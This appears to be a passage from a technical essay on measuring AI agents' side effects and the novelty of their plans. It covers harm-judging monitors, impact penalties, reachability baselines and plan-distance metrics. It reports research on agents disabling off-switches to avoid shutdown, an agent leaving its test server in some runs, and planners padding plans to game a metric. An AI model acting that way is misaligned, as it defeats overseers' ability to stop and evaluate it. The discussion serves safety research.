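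An assistant that opens a salary file makes no write, but it can now include the figures in its next email. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) was built around cases like this, and pairs trajectories that end in the same action but differ in what happened earlier. In a related example from a real marketing assistant, sending a promotional draft to an outside platform is routine unless the draft contains internal pricing.

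A checker that saw only the final action, including its visible content, detected 9% of 100 violations. A checker that also used earlier steps and the surrounding records to reconstruct the relevant state, such as approvals and the source of a draft's content, detected 96%. The researchers chose violations that no single action revealed, so the 9% is not an estimate of the detection rate in ordinary office work. Still, the comparison is a good reason to log reads. SABench doesn't log them, so its entries could be identical for a draft based on public prices and one based on confidential prices.

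### Judges that read the trajectory or the state

A complete record is of little use if the reader overlooks the important part. Setia and colleagues compared two judges that used the same language model and the same definition of harm. One judged the trajectory by reading the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The other saw neither the tool calls nor the final message but could inspect the environment after the run with read-only tools.

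The researchers used a file system and a web browser from one existing benchmark, and recorded desktop tasks from another, OS-Harm. They counted the harms that each judge caught:

| Environment | Both judges | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 61 |
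| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 | 127 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harms and the trajectory judge caught 60%. Flagging a run when either judge reported harm caught 86%. The state judge's lead comes from the file system and the browser, where the researchers looked specifically for harm that had changed the environment. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge did slightly better. In eight of the ten cases that only the trajectory judge caught, the harm was that the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused, and the environment did not change. A score based on effects would miss those cases too.

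Two of the state judge's misses are useful for designing a record. In one run, the agent deleted some documents, and the judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed because it had no snapshot from before the run. In the other, the agent installed a program to record keystrokes, which had not yet produced anything when the judge checked. A second snapshot some hours later might have shown the result.

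The wider coverage came with more false alarms. Among 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge raised 6, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. The state judge gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs, all of them harmless. The percentages could shift a good deal in a larger study, because the samples are small, each environment had only one agent model, and the researchers did not repeat the judgments to check their stability. The finding that each source contains evidence the other lacks is more secure.

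On the 150 OS-Harm runs, a single judge with both sources caught 69% of the harms, while the two separate judges together caught 77%. The single judge inspected the environment less once it had read an account of what happened, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1 for the state judge. This is a reason to have a program compute the full state diff before any model interprets it. Setia and colleagues point out that their results don't apply to a general diff of this kind, which would detect a file in an unexpected folder as long as the folder was inside the monitored area.

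### Plans that nobody has carried out

All these records require running the plan. If an agent has only proposed a plan, a score must use predicted effects, and the most direct way to predict them is to run the plan in a copy of the environment. According to *Planarian* (2026), the system then has to branch the state, so that one plan's side effects don't interfere with the next, and roll it back after a mistake. Priya's assistant could try five plans from the same starting calendar and produce five separate diffs. The copy must also intercept outgoing messages, because rolling back the calendar does not retract an email.

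Cong and colleagues used a sandbox to check actions that a company's marketing agent had proposed. Their auditing model flagged actions that seemed likely to break policy. They then replayed each flagged action in the sandbox from its reconstructed state and applied fixed rules to the event log to determine whether the action would have caused a violation. Over four weeks, only 8% of workflows ended in a violation, but the measure of unresolved risk, which counts only violations that the replay confirmed, was 61%. Part of the difference came from drafts that contained restricted information but that the agent had not yet sent.

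Checking a whole plan is harder than checking one final action. Later steps often depend on what the software returns, so the agent usually has to run in the sandbox. The sandbox must also have the same sharing settings as the real office, or a harmful effect may be wrongly predicted to be harmless. It also won't show how Priya's colleagues would respond to a message. One advantage of their absence is that nobody else changes the calendar while the plan is running.

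## Separating the plan's effects from what would have happened anyway

In a live office, a state diff also contains changes that the agent had nothing to do with, such as a colleague accepting an unrelated invitation. A log of the agent's own writes, like the one behind *Task Success Is Not Enough*, leaves these out, but it also leaves out changes that other people make because of the plan. Suppose Priya's assistant moves the budget review from 10 am to 2 pm, and one attendee declines because of a clash. The assistant's log doesn't include the decline, though it would not have happened without the plan. A plan can also prevent events, which neither the diff nor the log records. In this example, the calendar no longer sends the 9:45 reminders for the 10 am meeting.

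Isolating a plan's effects therefore means comparing the actual state with the state that would have existed without the plan. Much of the work on this comparison comes from research on impact measures in the late 2010s. The researchers wanted to train agents to avoid side effects without having to list them all, so they subtracted a penalty for impact from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

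$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the task reward outweighs the penalty. An agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because the shortcut saves it very little. A novelty score doesn't require $r$ or $\beta$, but its designer still has to choose a baseline and a deviation measure.

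### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which an ordinary state diff uses. Under this baseline, every change counts as the agent's, including the colleague's acceptance. In training, this gives the agent a reason to obstruct other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. They call this *interference*.

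The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. For example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is then intact but would have been broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty at every step. It can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. This is called *offsetting*: the agent keeps the reward but undoes its own good effect.

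A score computed after the run creates no such incentive unless a developer also uses it to select plans. It would still be misleading, because an agent that rescued a vase and then destroyed it would score the same as one that never moved. The vase is broken at the end in both worlds, so the comparison shows no effect.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to solve this problem. The baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the penalty stops, and putting it back counts as a new effect. This clearly improves a novelty score, because the record now contains both the rescue and its reversal.

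The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the only immediate difference is the vase's position. When the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline doesn't count the damage, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by simulating the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing, and comparing the results. The agent stays idle in both simulations. In Priya's office, the attendee may decline hours after the assistant moved the review, so only a rollout from the moment of the move would attribute the refusal to the plan.

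The three baselines would treat changes in the office as follows, assuming that the simulations predict people's responses correctly:

| Event | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague accepts an unrelated invitation | Effect | Not an effect | Not an effect |
| An attendee declines because of the new time | Effect | Effect | Effect |
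| The 9:45 reminders do not go out | Not an effect | Effect | Effect |
| The assistant makes the calendar public, then private again | Not an effect | Not an effect | Two effects |

Both inaction baselines also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. Priya's assistant might be responsible for paying the office phone bill. If it did nothing, the phone company would eventually cut off the line, so a plan that cancelled the contract might appear to have no lasting effect on the line.

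### Three ways to measure the deviation

All three measures depend on what the agent could still do after the change. The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant states count as less reachable. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is just the highest achievable probability of ever getting there.

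*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to return to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Suppose Priya's office has three documents without backups, which the assistant can delete but not restore. If it deletes one, it can never get back to the baseline with all three, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the unreachability is 1, the same as if it had deleted all three. The measure reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, however small, and further damage doesn't increase it. An agent trained with this penalty would have no reason to spare the other two documents after deleting the first.

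*Relative reachability* avoids this problem by counting every state that the agent can no longer reach. If the environment has $m$ possible states $x$, the measure is the average loss of reachability across them, with any gain counted as zero:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} \max\big\{0,\; R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big\}$$

Each of the three documents either exists or doesn't, so there are eight possible states, and the assistant can reach all of them from the baseline. After one deletion it can reach only four, a loss of 4/8, or 0.5. After three deletions it can reach only the empty state, a loss of 7/8, or 0.875. The measure increases with each deletion, but not in proportion to the damage, since the first deletion adds 0.5 and the third only 0.125.

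*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. For a set of goals $\mathcal{R}$, let $V_r(s)$ be the most reward that an agent in state $s$ could earn if it pursued goal $r$. The deviation is the average change:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Suppose there are four goals: sending a client each of the three documents, and correcting an entry in the payroll system, which the assistant can't currently open. Each goal has a value of 1 if the assistant could achieve it and 0 if not. Deleting one document changes one of the four values, so the deviation is 0.25, and deleting all three gives 0.75. Gaining access to the payroll system also gives 0.25, because it makes the fourth goal achievable. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would be zero in that last case, provided the assistant could give the access up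 again.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the training method in *Conservative Agency*, applies this measure to each action $a$, with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, as the baseline:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task reward, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could still obtain for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

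Turner and colleagues use the example of an agent about to be shut down to explain why they penalise gains as well as losses. An agent that stays on can achieve far more than one that is off, so escaping shutdown increases nearly every $Q_i$. A penalty for losses alone would not deter the agent from escaping.

### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure. In each gridworld, they trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged its performance over 20 random seeds. They scaled the results so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the unwanted behaviour, such as taking the sushi, scored 0.

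In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8. Adding a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility reduced the score to 0 with the starting-state baseline, but raised it to nearly 1 with either the inaction or the stepwise baseline. In the vase world, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, it scored 0 because it put the vase back. The stepwise baseline prevented this with every measure.

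A third gridworld has a box in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it has to stay. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can push it back later, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Since neither route allows a return to the exact starting state, the unreachability measure gives both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route with every baseline. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer route.

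These results are a best case because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one with the best true performance, which the agent could not observe. They also used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Turner and colleagues compared variants of their method in five gridworlds. The unwanted outcomes were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet that was moving towards a person. "Yes" means that the agent achieved the best available outcome:

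| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with the starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same, with inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
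| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The version without rollouts fails the off-switch test because the agent has two steps to disable the switch before it is shut down, so doing nothing on the first step still leaves it a chance on the second. If staying on is the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. The penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the study's discount factor of 0.996, if the comparison were with an actual shutdown.

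Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table does not show that attainable utility is a better measure. Their more surprising result was that random auxiliary goals worked, and that as few as five were enough.

### A larger test in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells have no effect on its reward, so any damage to them is a side effect. To score this damage, the researchers compared the final arrangement of green cells with the arrangement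 that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

In the gridworlds, each agent had used 30 random auxiliary goals. Here it used only one, which came from a neural network that had learned to compress images of the game into a single number. The results, relative to an agent trained with the same algorithm (PPO) but no penalty, were:

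| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, static world | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells, static world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells, static world | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, world with random growth | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also trained an agent with a much simpler penalty, which counted cells that differed from their starting values. In static worlds, this agent often caused fewer side effects than one trained with attainable utility preservation, although it earned less reward. In the world with random growth, where cells change without the agent, it wandered and usually earned no reward. Comparing cells with their starting values had worked only while the agent was the main source of change.

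These results are limited because the researchers tested the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more environments. The side-effect score also depends on knowing how the world would have developed without the agent. A simulator can provide this, but nobody can rerun Thursday in Priya's office without the assistant. Even in a simulator, random events make two runs without the agent differ, so the score would need many such runs to separate the plan's effects from ordinary variation.

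### Attempts with language-model agents

Nobody appears to have computed relative reachability or attainable utility, in their original form, for language-model agents in realistic software. *SafeLife 1.0* warned in 2019 that such measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes them as limited to relatively simple environments, mainly because they require observable states. The number of states is another obstacle, because the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and an office system with 300 independent on/off settings has $2^{300}$ of them, or about $10^{90}$.

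One response is to have a language model write a small model of the situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models and nine simple games, each with a reference model that the researchers wrote. Of 135 generated models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference in structure. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because two valid models can divide the same situation into states differently. Others could change the result of an impact measure. For example, if the generated model leaves out the only action that restores a document, deleting the document looks irreversible.

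Another approach is to estimate *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's choice of action influences later states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it in state $s_t$ as

$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $s_*$ is a randomly chosen future state. The denominator averages over what the agent usually does in $s_t$, so the implicit baseline is typical behaviour, not inaction. The researchers estimate the ratio from the text of many runs. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. Typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones averaged −0.094. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.)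 The estimate rose when the agent gained access to more of the environment, although nobody had labelled logging in as important.

The same study includes two cases where high empowerment did not indicate success. In a customer-service simulation, small models called tools that didn't exist and received many different error messages. This variety raised the empowerment estimate but gave the models no useful control. In a copy of the Reddit website, one model left the test server and visited real websites in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues treat the resulting increase in the estimate as artificial because it had nothing to do with the task. But leaving the test server is a real change, so a score that measures effects should detect it.

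A simpler approach checks whether an action can be reversed. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, block a tool call unless their system can find a sequence of calls that would undo it. Each step $u$ in that sequence $\pi$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, based on rules that a person wrote for each tool, and the weakest step determines the result:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

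This has the same limitation as unreachability, because the score is 0 whether there is one irreversible step or a hundred. The check improved average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger models often did worse with it. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the check prevented, so the experiment provides little evidence about the check's value for safety.

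Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, show that even undoing a change can have side effects. In one of their tests, an agent edits a file, a colleague then edits a separate paragraph, and someone restores the version from before the agent's edit. The file matches its starting state, but comparing it with either inaction baseline would reveal that the colleague's work is gone. They also describe a database case in which an agent creates a table, another person adds a row, and removing the table deletes that row. Only the stepwise baseline records this loss, because the row did not exist in the starting state and could not have existed if the agent had never created the table.

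Deciding what counts as reversible is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from fully reversible to irreversible. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the original class. The mismatches were partly due to uncertainty over whether a rating should account for outsiders possibly having seen the change. A designer would have to settle such questions before using reversibility as a feature, though a review by one person can't show how often independent experts would disagree.

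Two further studies are less directly relevant. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces attainable values with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test of robotic manipulation, reports that a vision-language model could hardly identify irreversible states when asked to. Simple classifiers could detect these states from the model's internal image features, but they did not generalise across very different kinds of task.

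### Why a large impact is not a novel one

Even if someone solved all these problems and could compute the attainable utility of any plan exactly, the result would measure the size of a change, not its novelty. A company that demolishes a building every week has a large impact each time, because it permanently eliminates many possible uses of that building, but the fortieth demolition is much like the others. Making Priya's calendar public for the first time is novel, but its impact can be small because she can easily reverse it.

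None of the formulas contains a reference set of earlier plans, so a plan gets the same impact score the first time an agent tries it and the thousandth time, as long as the circumstances are the same. But the plan should be less novel by the thousandth time. Impact also combines different changes into one number. In the earlier example, deleting a document and gaining access to the payroll system both scored 0.25.

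Still, impact measures provide a counterfactual comparison, which a novelty score needs. Without it, a score could rate the assistant's plan as novel because a colleague did something unusual that afternoon. The stepwise baseline with rollouts is the best available option, although outside a simulator it requires predicting what other people would have done.

The other is a description of which options the plan removed or created. *Conservative Agency* treats each auxiliary goal as one dimension of a space, and the penalty adds up the changes across all dimensions. A novelty score could keep the separate changes instead:

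$$\big(V_1(s) - V_1(s'),\; \dots,\; V_n(s) - V_n(s')\big)$$

For the four goals in the office example, deleting the first document gives $(-1, 0, 0, 0)$ and gaining payroll access gives $(0, 0, 0, +1)$. The two plans have equal impact but different effects, and we could score novelty by comparing each list with those from earlier runs.

The goals would have to be chosen differently, though. Turner and colleagues suspected that a single random goal was enough in SafeLife because destroying patterns reduces the value of many goals at once. This helps with limiting impact, since almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But goals whose values rise and fall together show little about a plan's effects beyond their size. A more useful set would include goals that respond to different kinds of change, such as reading Priya's calendar from outside the office, spending the office's money and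 restoring a deleted file.

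## Choosing the features by which effects are compared

After the baseline comparison removes changes made by others, the evaluator must still choose which of the remaining differences to count. Suppose one run moves Priya's budget review to 2 pm and books Room 4, and another moves it to 2 pm and books Room 5. Their effects count as different only if the behaviour descriptor includes the room. Whether it should include the room depends on the purpose of the comparison.

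Researchers in *automated planning* faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Some users want several distinct plans to choose from, so the planner needs a measure of how different two plans are.

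### Actions, states and causal links

In 2007, Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, proposed three distances that need no special knowledge of the subject. One compares the actions in two plans, and another compares the states that the plans pass through. The last compares *causal links*, which record that one action supplied a condition that another action needed. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of actions in plan $\pi$, the action distance is

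$$\delta_a(\pi,\pi') = \frac{|A(\pi)\setminus A(\pi')| + |A(\pi')\setminus A(\pi)|}{|A(\pi)|+|A(\pi')|}$$

which is 0 for plans with the same actions and 1 for plans with none in common. The other distances count differing states or links in the same way.

Two plans can be the same by one of the three measures and different by another. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with three plans for one goal. Plan P carries out three actions at once, and plan Q carries out the same three in sequence. Plan R is also sequential and passes through the same states as Q, but uses different actions for two steps. P and Q are identical and R is different when the plans are compared by actions or causal links, but Q and R are identical and P is different when they are compared by states.

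The measures also require different information. The action distance needs only the plans. The causal-link distance needs a model of every action's conditions and effects, which office software rarely includes. The state distance needs a simulator or a record of each run, but it can compare plans written in different notations, such as an assistant's tool calls and a secretary's mouse clicks. This matters if the reference set contains human work.

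The state distance is the closest of the three to a measure of effects. On a set of delivery problems, Srivastava and colleagues found that plans chosen to differ in their actions also differed in their states, with an average state distance 1.26 times the action distance. Plans chosen to differ in their states had an average action distance only 0.485 times the state distance. Comparing actions might therefore be enough on these problems, but the result would change in an environment where many actions had the same effect or no lasting effect.

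### A pointless detour

Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, uses a small road network to show this. A driver has to get from S to G. There are four towns between them, A, B, C and D, and one road leads from S to each town and another from each town to G. Each town also has a dead-end road. Three of the possible plans are:

- Direct: S → A → G
- Detour: S → A → X → A → G, where X is the end of A's dead-end road
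- Other town: S → B → G

Bryce's action distance divides the number of actions found in only one of the plans by the number of distinct actions in the two plans together:

$$D_A(\pi,\pi') = \frac{|A(\pi)\,\triangle\,A(\pi')|}{|A(\pi)\cup A(\pi')|}$$

The direct plan has two actions, and the detour plan has the same two plus two more, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. (Bryce's table has 2/6 for this pair, which is the result of the 2007 formula, where the divisor is the sum of the plans' lengths.) A distance of 0.5 is halfway between identical and completely different, although the driver who takes the detour ends up in the same place and has just wasted some petrol.

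Comparing states only reduces the problem. The direct plan passes through S, A and G, and the detour adds X, so one state in four differs and the distance is 0.25. Comparing causal links makes the problem worse. In the detour plan, the driver can leave A for G only after coming back from X, so the return trip supplies the condition for the last step. The plans share only two of their six distinct links, so the distance is 0.67.

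Bryce's solution is to compare *landmarks*, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. Some landmarks have alternatives. For example, every route has to pass through A, B, C or D, and the plan determines which. If $L_{>1}$ is the set of landmarks with alternatives, and $\phi(\pi)$ contains the alternatives of landmark $\phi$ that plan $\pi$ satisfies, the distance is

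$$D_L(\pi,\pi') = \frac{1}{|L_{>1}|}\sum_{\phi\in L_{>1}} \frac{|\phi(\pi)\,\triangle\,\phi(\pi')|}{|\phi(\pi)\cup\phi(\pi')|}$$

The direct plan and the detour both satisfy the landmark by passing through A, so their distance is 0. The plan through B is at a distance of 1 from both. Dividing by the union in every case, the distances are:

| Plans compared | Actions | States | Causal links | Landmarks | Final state only |
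|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and detour | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct and other town | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Detour and other town | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A planner that searches for a large action distance can exploit this weakness. Bryce tested one such planner, LPG-d, on longer versions of the network and found that it added pointless return trips, which increased the action distance between its plans. On standard problems from planning competitions, plan sets with a large action distance often had a small landmark distance, but sets with a large landmark distance also had a large action distance.

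Comparing plans by landmarks can also miss real differences. In another of Bryce's networks, the driver can reach A through either of two villages. The action distance between the two routes is 4/5, but their landmark distance is 0 because the software doesn't identify the choice of village as a landmark. A suitable landmark does exist and would separate the routes.

Landmarks have a more serious drawback for measuring effects, because they cover only what the goal requires. The plan that makes Priya's calendar public satisfies the same landmarks as the plan that only moves the review, so the distance between them is 0. Ignoring steps that don't contribute to the goal, as Bryce wanted to do, removes side effects as well as detours.

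### Extra steps and interchangeable objects

Other attempts to deal with padding have the same difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that one of two "different" plans was sometimes just much longer than the other, so they tried requiring each plan to contain enough actions that the other lacks. The detour fails this test because the direct plan has no actions that the detour lacks. But the plan that moves the review and also shares the calendar fails for the same reason.

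Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, count how many plans in a set remain after removing those that only pad or reorder another. Their implementation of an earlier method, which guides the search by action distance, produced 1,848 plans for a set of depot problems, but only 54 were unique in this sense. For a set of driving problems, 855 of 5,083 were unique. A large number of plans therefore doesn't show that a planner has found many different approaches. However, this count would also discard the calendar-sharing plan if the set contained the ordinary one, because as written it is the ordinary plan with an extra step.

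Whether an extra step is padding or a side effect depends on what it changes, and a list of actions doesn't include that information. Comparing the environment's state before and after the plan would leave out the detour but include the public calendar.

States can also contain too much detail. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two 15-step plans for moving crates between depots. The plans differ only in which truck they use. Nine steps in each plan name the truck, so the plans share six of 24 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical. Their similarity by states is 0.79, because most facts in each state don't concern the trucks.

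The researchers consider the plans equivalent and propose a measure that gives them a similarity of 1. It compares when each part of the goal is achieved. They write one letter per step, using A, B or C for the part of the goal achieved at that step and X if there is none. Two plans for a planetary rover might then be

$$\texttt{XXBXXXXAXC} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \texttt{XXXCBXXXXA}$$

These differ in five of ten positions, so their similarity is 0.5. The action measure would give a similarity of 1 to any two plans that contain the same actions in a different order. But the new measure is sensitive to timing as well as order. An extra lookup at the start of one plan would shift all its letters by one position, and the plans would seem less similar even though they achieved everything in the same order.

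Treating the trucks as equivalent is also a judgment. Booking Room 4 has the same effect as booking Room 5 for most purposes if the rooms are alike, but the difference matters if only Room 4 has step-free access and an attendee uses a wheelchair. The two plans don't show which is the case.

### Compression instead of features

In *Measuring Plan Diversity*, Goldman and Kuter (2015) propose measuring the distance between two plans by how surprising one is to somebody who already knows the other. This distance doesn't require a list of features. They object that earlier measures lack a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results for the same plans.

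Their theoretical starting point is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. No program can calculate this in general, so they approximate it with ordinary compression software. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the *normalized compression distance* is

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

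Suppose two plans compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 550 bytes together. The distance is (550 − 400)/500, or 0.3, because the compressor can encode most of one plan by referring to the other. Goldman and Kuter compared this measure with earlier ones and found strengths and weaknesses in each. They also tried several compressors, since the result depends on the compressor.

Success on simple cases may not carry over to realistic ones. *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* (Merivuori and Roos) discusses using compression to work out which copies of a document descend from which. In earlier tests, software for this purpose did well on simple cases but poorly on a more complex and realistic collection.

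If we compressed state diffs instead of plans, the format of the record would determine how much weight each change gets. For example, a calendar program may give each new event a random identifier of 26 characters. The compressor can't shorten random characters much, so the identifier would add more to the distance than a change from "private" to "public". Someone could delete the identifiers first, but that would also be a form of feature selection.

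### Running the plans in a game

The most direct way to test whether plans have different consequences is to carry them out. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, did this in Wargus, a strategy game in which armies fight on a map. Each plan controlled one team against a team run by the computer. Units could move, or attack or guard a location, and the score depended on the damage the team inflicted and suffered.

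The researchers compared two distances. The *quantitative* distance counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, so attacking with archers is as far from attacking with foot soldiers as it is from building a wall. The *qualitative* distance uses a single feature chosen with knowledge of the game. It is 1 if the attacking armies consist of different types of unit and 0 if they don't. The researchers used a planner that sometimes made random choices as a baseline.

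For each of five battle scenarios, each method produced three sets of four plans. The researchers ran every plan four times and averaged its score, then counted the distinct averages in each set. Averaging their counts over the 15 sets gives:

| Method | Distinct scores per set of four plans |
|---|---|
| Unit type (qualitative) | 3.2 |
| Action differences (quantitative) | 2.3 |
| Random choices | 1.1 |

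One relevant feature therefore predicted different consequences better than a count of all actions did. The quantitative method also tended to add unnecessary actions to increase the distance, as LPG-d did on the road network.

The comparison somewhat favours the unit-type distance, because Coman and Muñoz-Avila chose the feature partly on the grounds that the number of points lost depends on which units are lost, so they had reason to expect it to affect the score. The game also involves chance, which alone can make two averages of four runs differ. Even so, the experiment tests what a user of the plans would notice, whereas most studies of plan diversity at the time only compared the plans with one another. Coman (2012), in *Solution Diversity in Planning*, reports greater variation for qualitatively different plans in tests that measured the length of the battle as well as the score.

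Like an impact measure, a single score still combines different effects, so two battles can end with the same score even if different units survive.

### Behaviour descriptors in novelty search

Novelty search, an evolutionary method, depends heavily on the choice of behaviour descriptor. Researchers have designed descriptors by hand, derived them from generic logs, and used machine learning to learn them.

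The best-known hand-made descriptor comes from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's experiments with simulated robots in mazes, which described each run only by the robot's final position. Two robots that reach the same spot by different corridors count as identical, and a robot that stops in an unvisited corner counts as novel. This works well because finding the exit requires reaching new places. The same descriptor would be useless for finding robots that use less battery power.

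A *generic* descriptor records everything the robot senses and does at each step, so its designer doesn't need to know in advance which parts matter. It applies to almost any robot, but it also records many differences that have no consequences. If one robot waits a moment and then does exactly what another did, a step-by-step comparison may show the two runs differing at almost every step. A full log of an office assistant's reads and writes would have similar problems.

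*Learned* descriptors leave the choice of features to a neural network. Paolo, Coninx and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses observations into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct them, and use that list as the descriptor. This avoids designing features by hand, but the network learns to keep whatever helps it reconstruct typical observations. If only one in 500 office runs changes a sharing permission, leaving out that permission hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so the descriptor could omit the change that an auditor wants to find.

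The choice of space also determines where a search goes. Lehman and Stanley tried a version of the maze with a gap in the outer wall. A robot could always reach a new position by driving farther away, and much of the search took place outside the maze. The search rarely found the exit and had no clear advantage over ordinary search, which rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit.

If the descriptor includes the number of files created, an agent working in an office can always do something new by creating one more. Even if nobody uses the score to guide a search, a run that creates 4,000 temporary files could seem far more novel than one that publishes a calendar. A designer can prevent this by limiting the range of a feature, such as by recording only whether a run created no files, a few or many. The limits should fit the purpose, since an office worried about full disks would need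 the actual number.

### Criteria stated in advance

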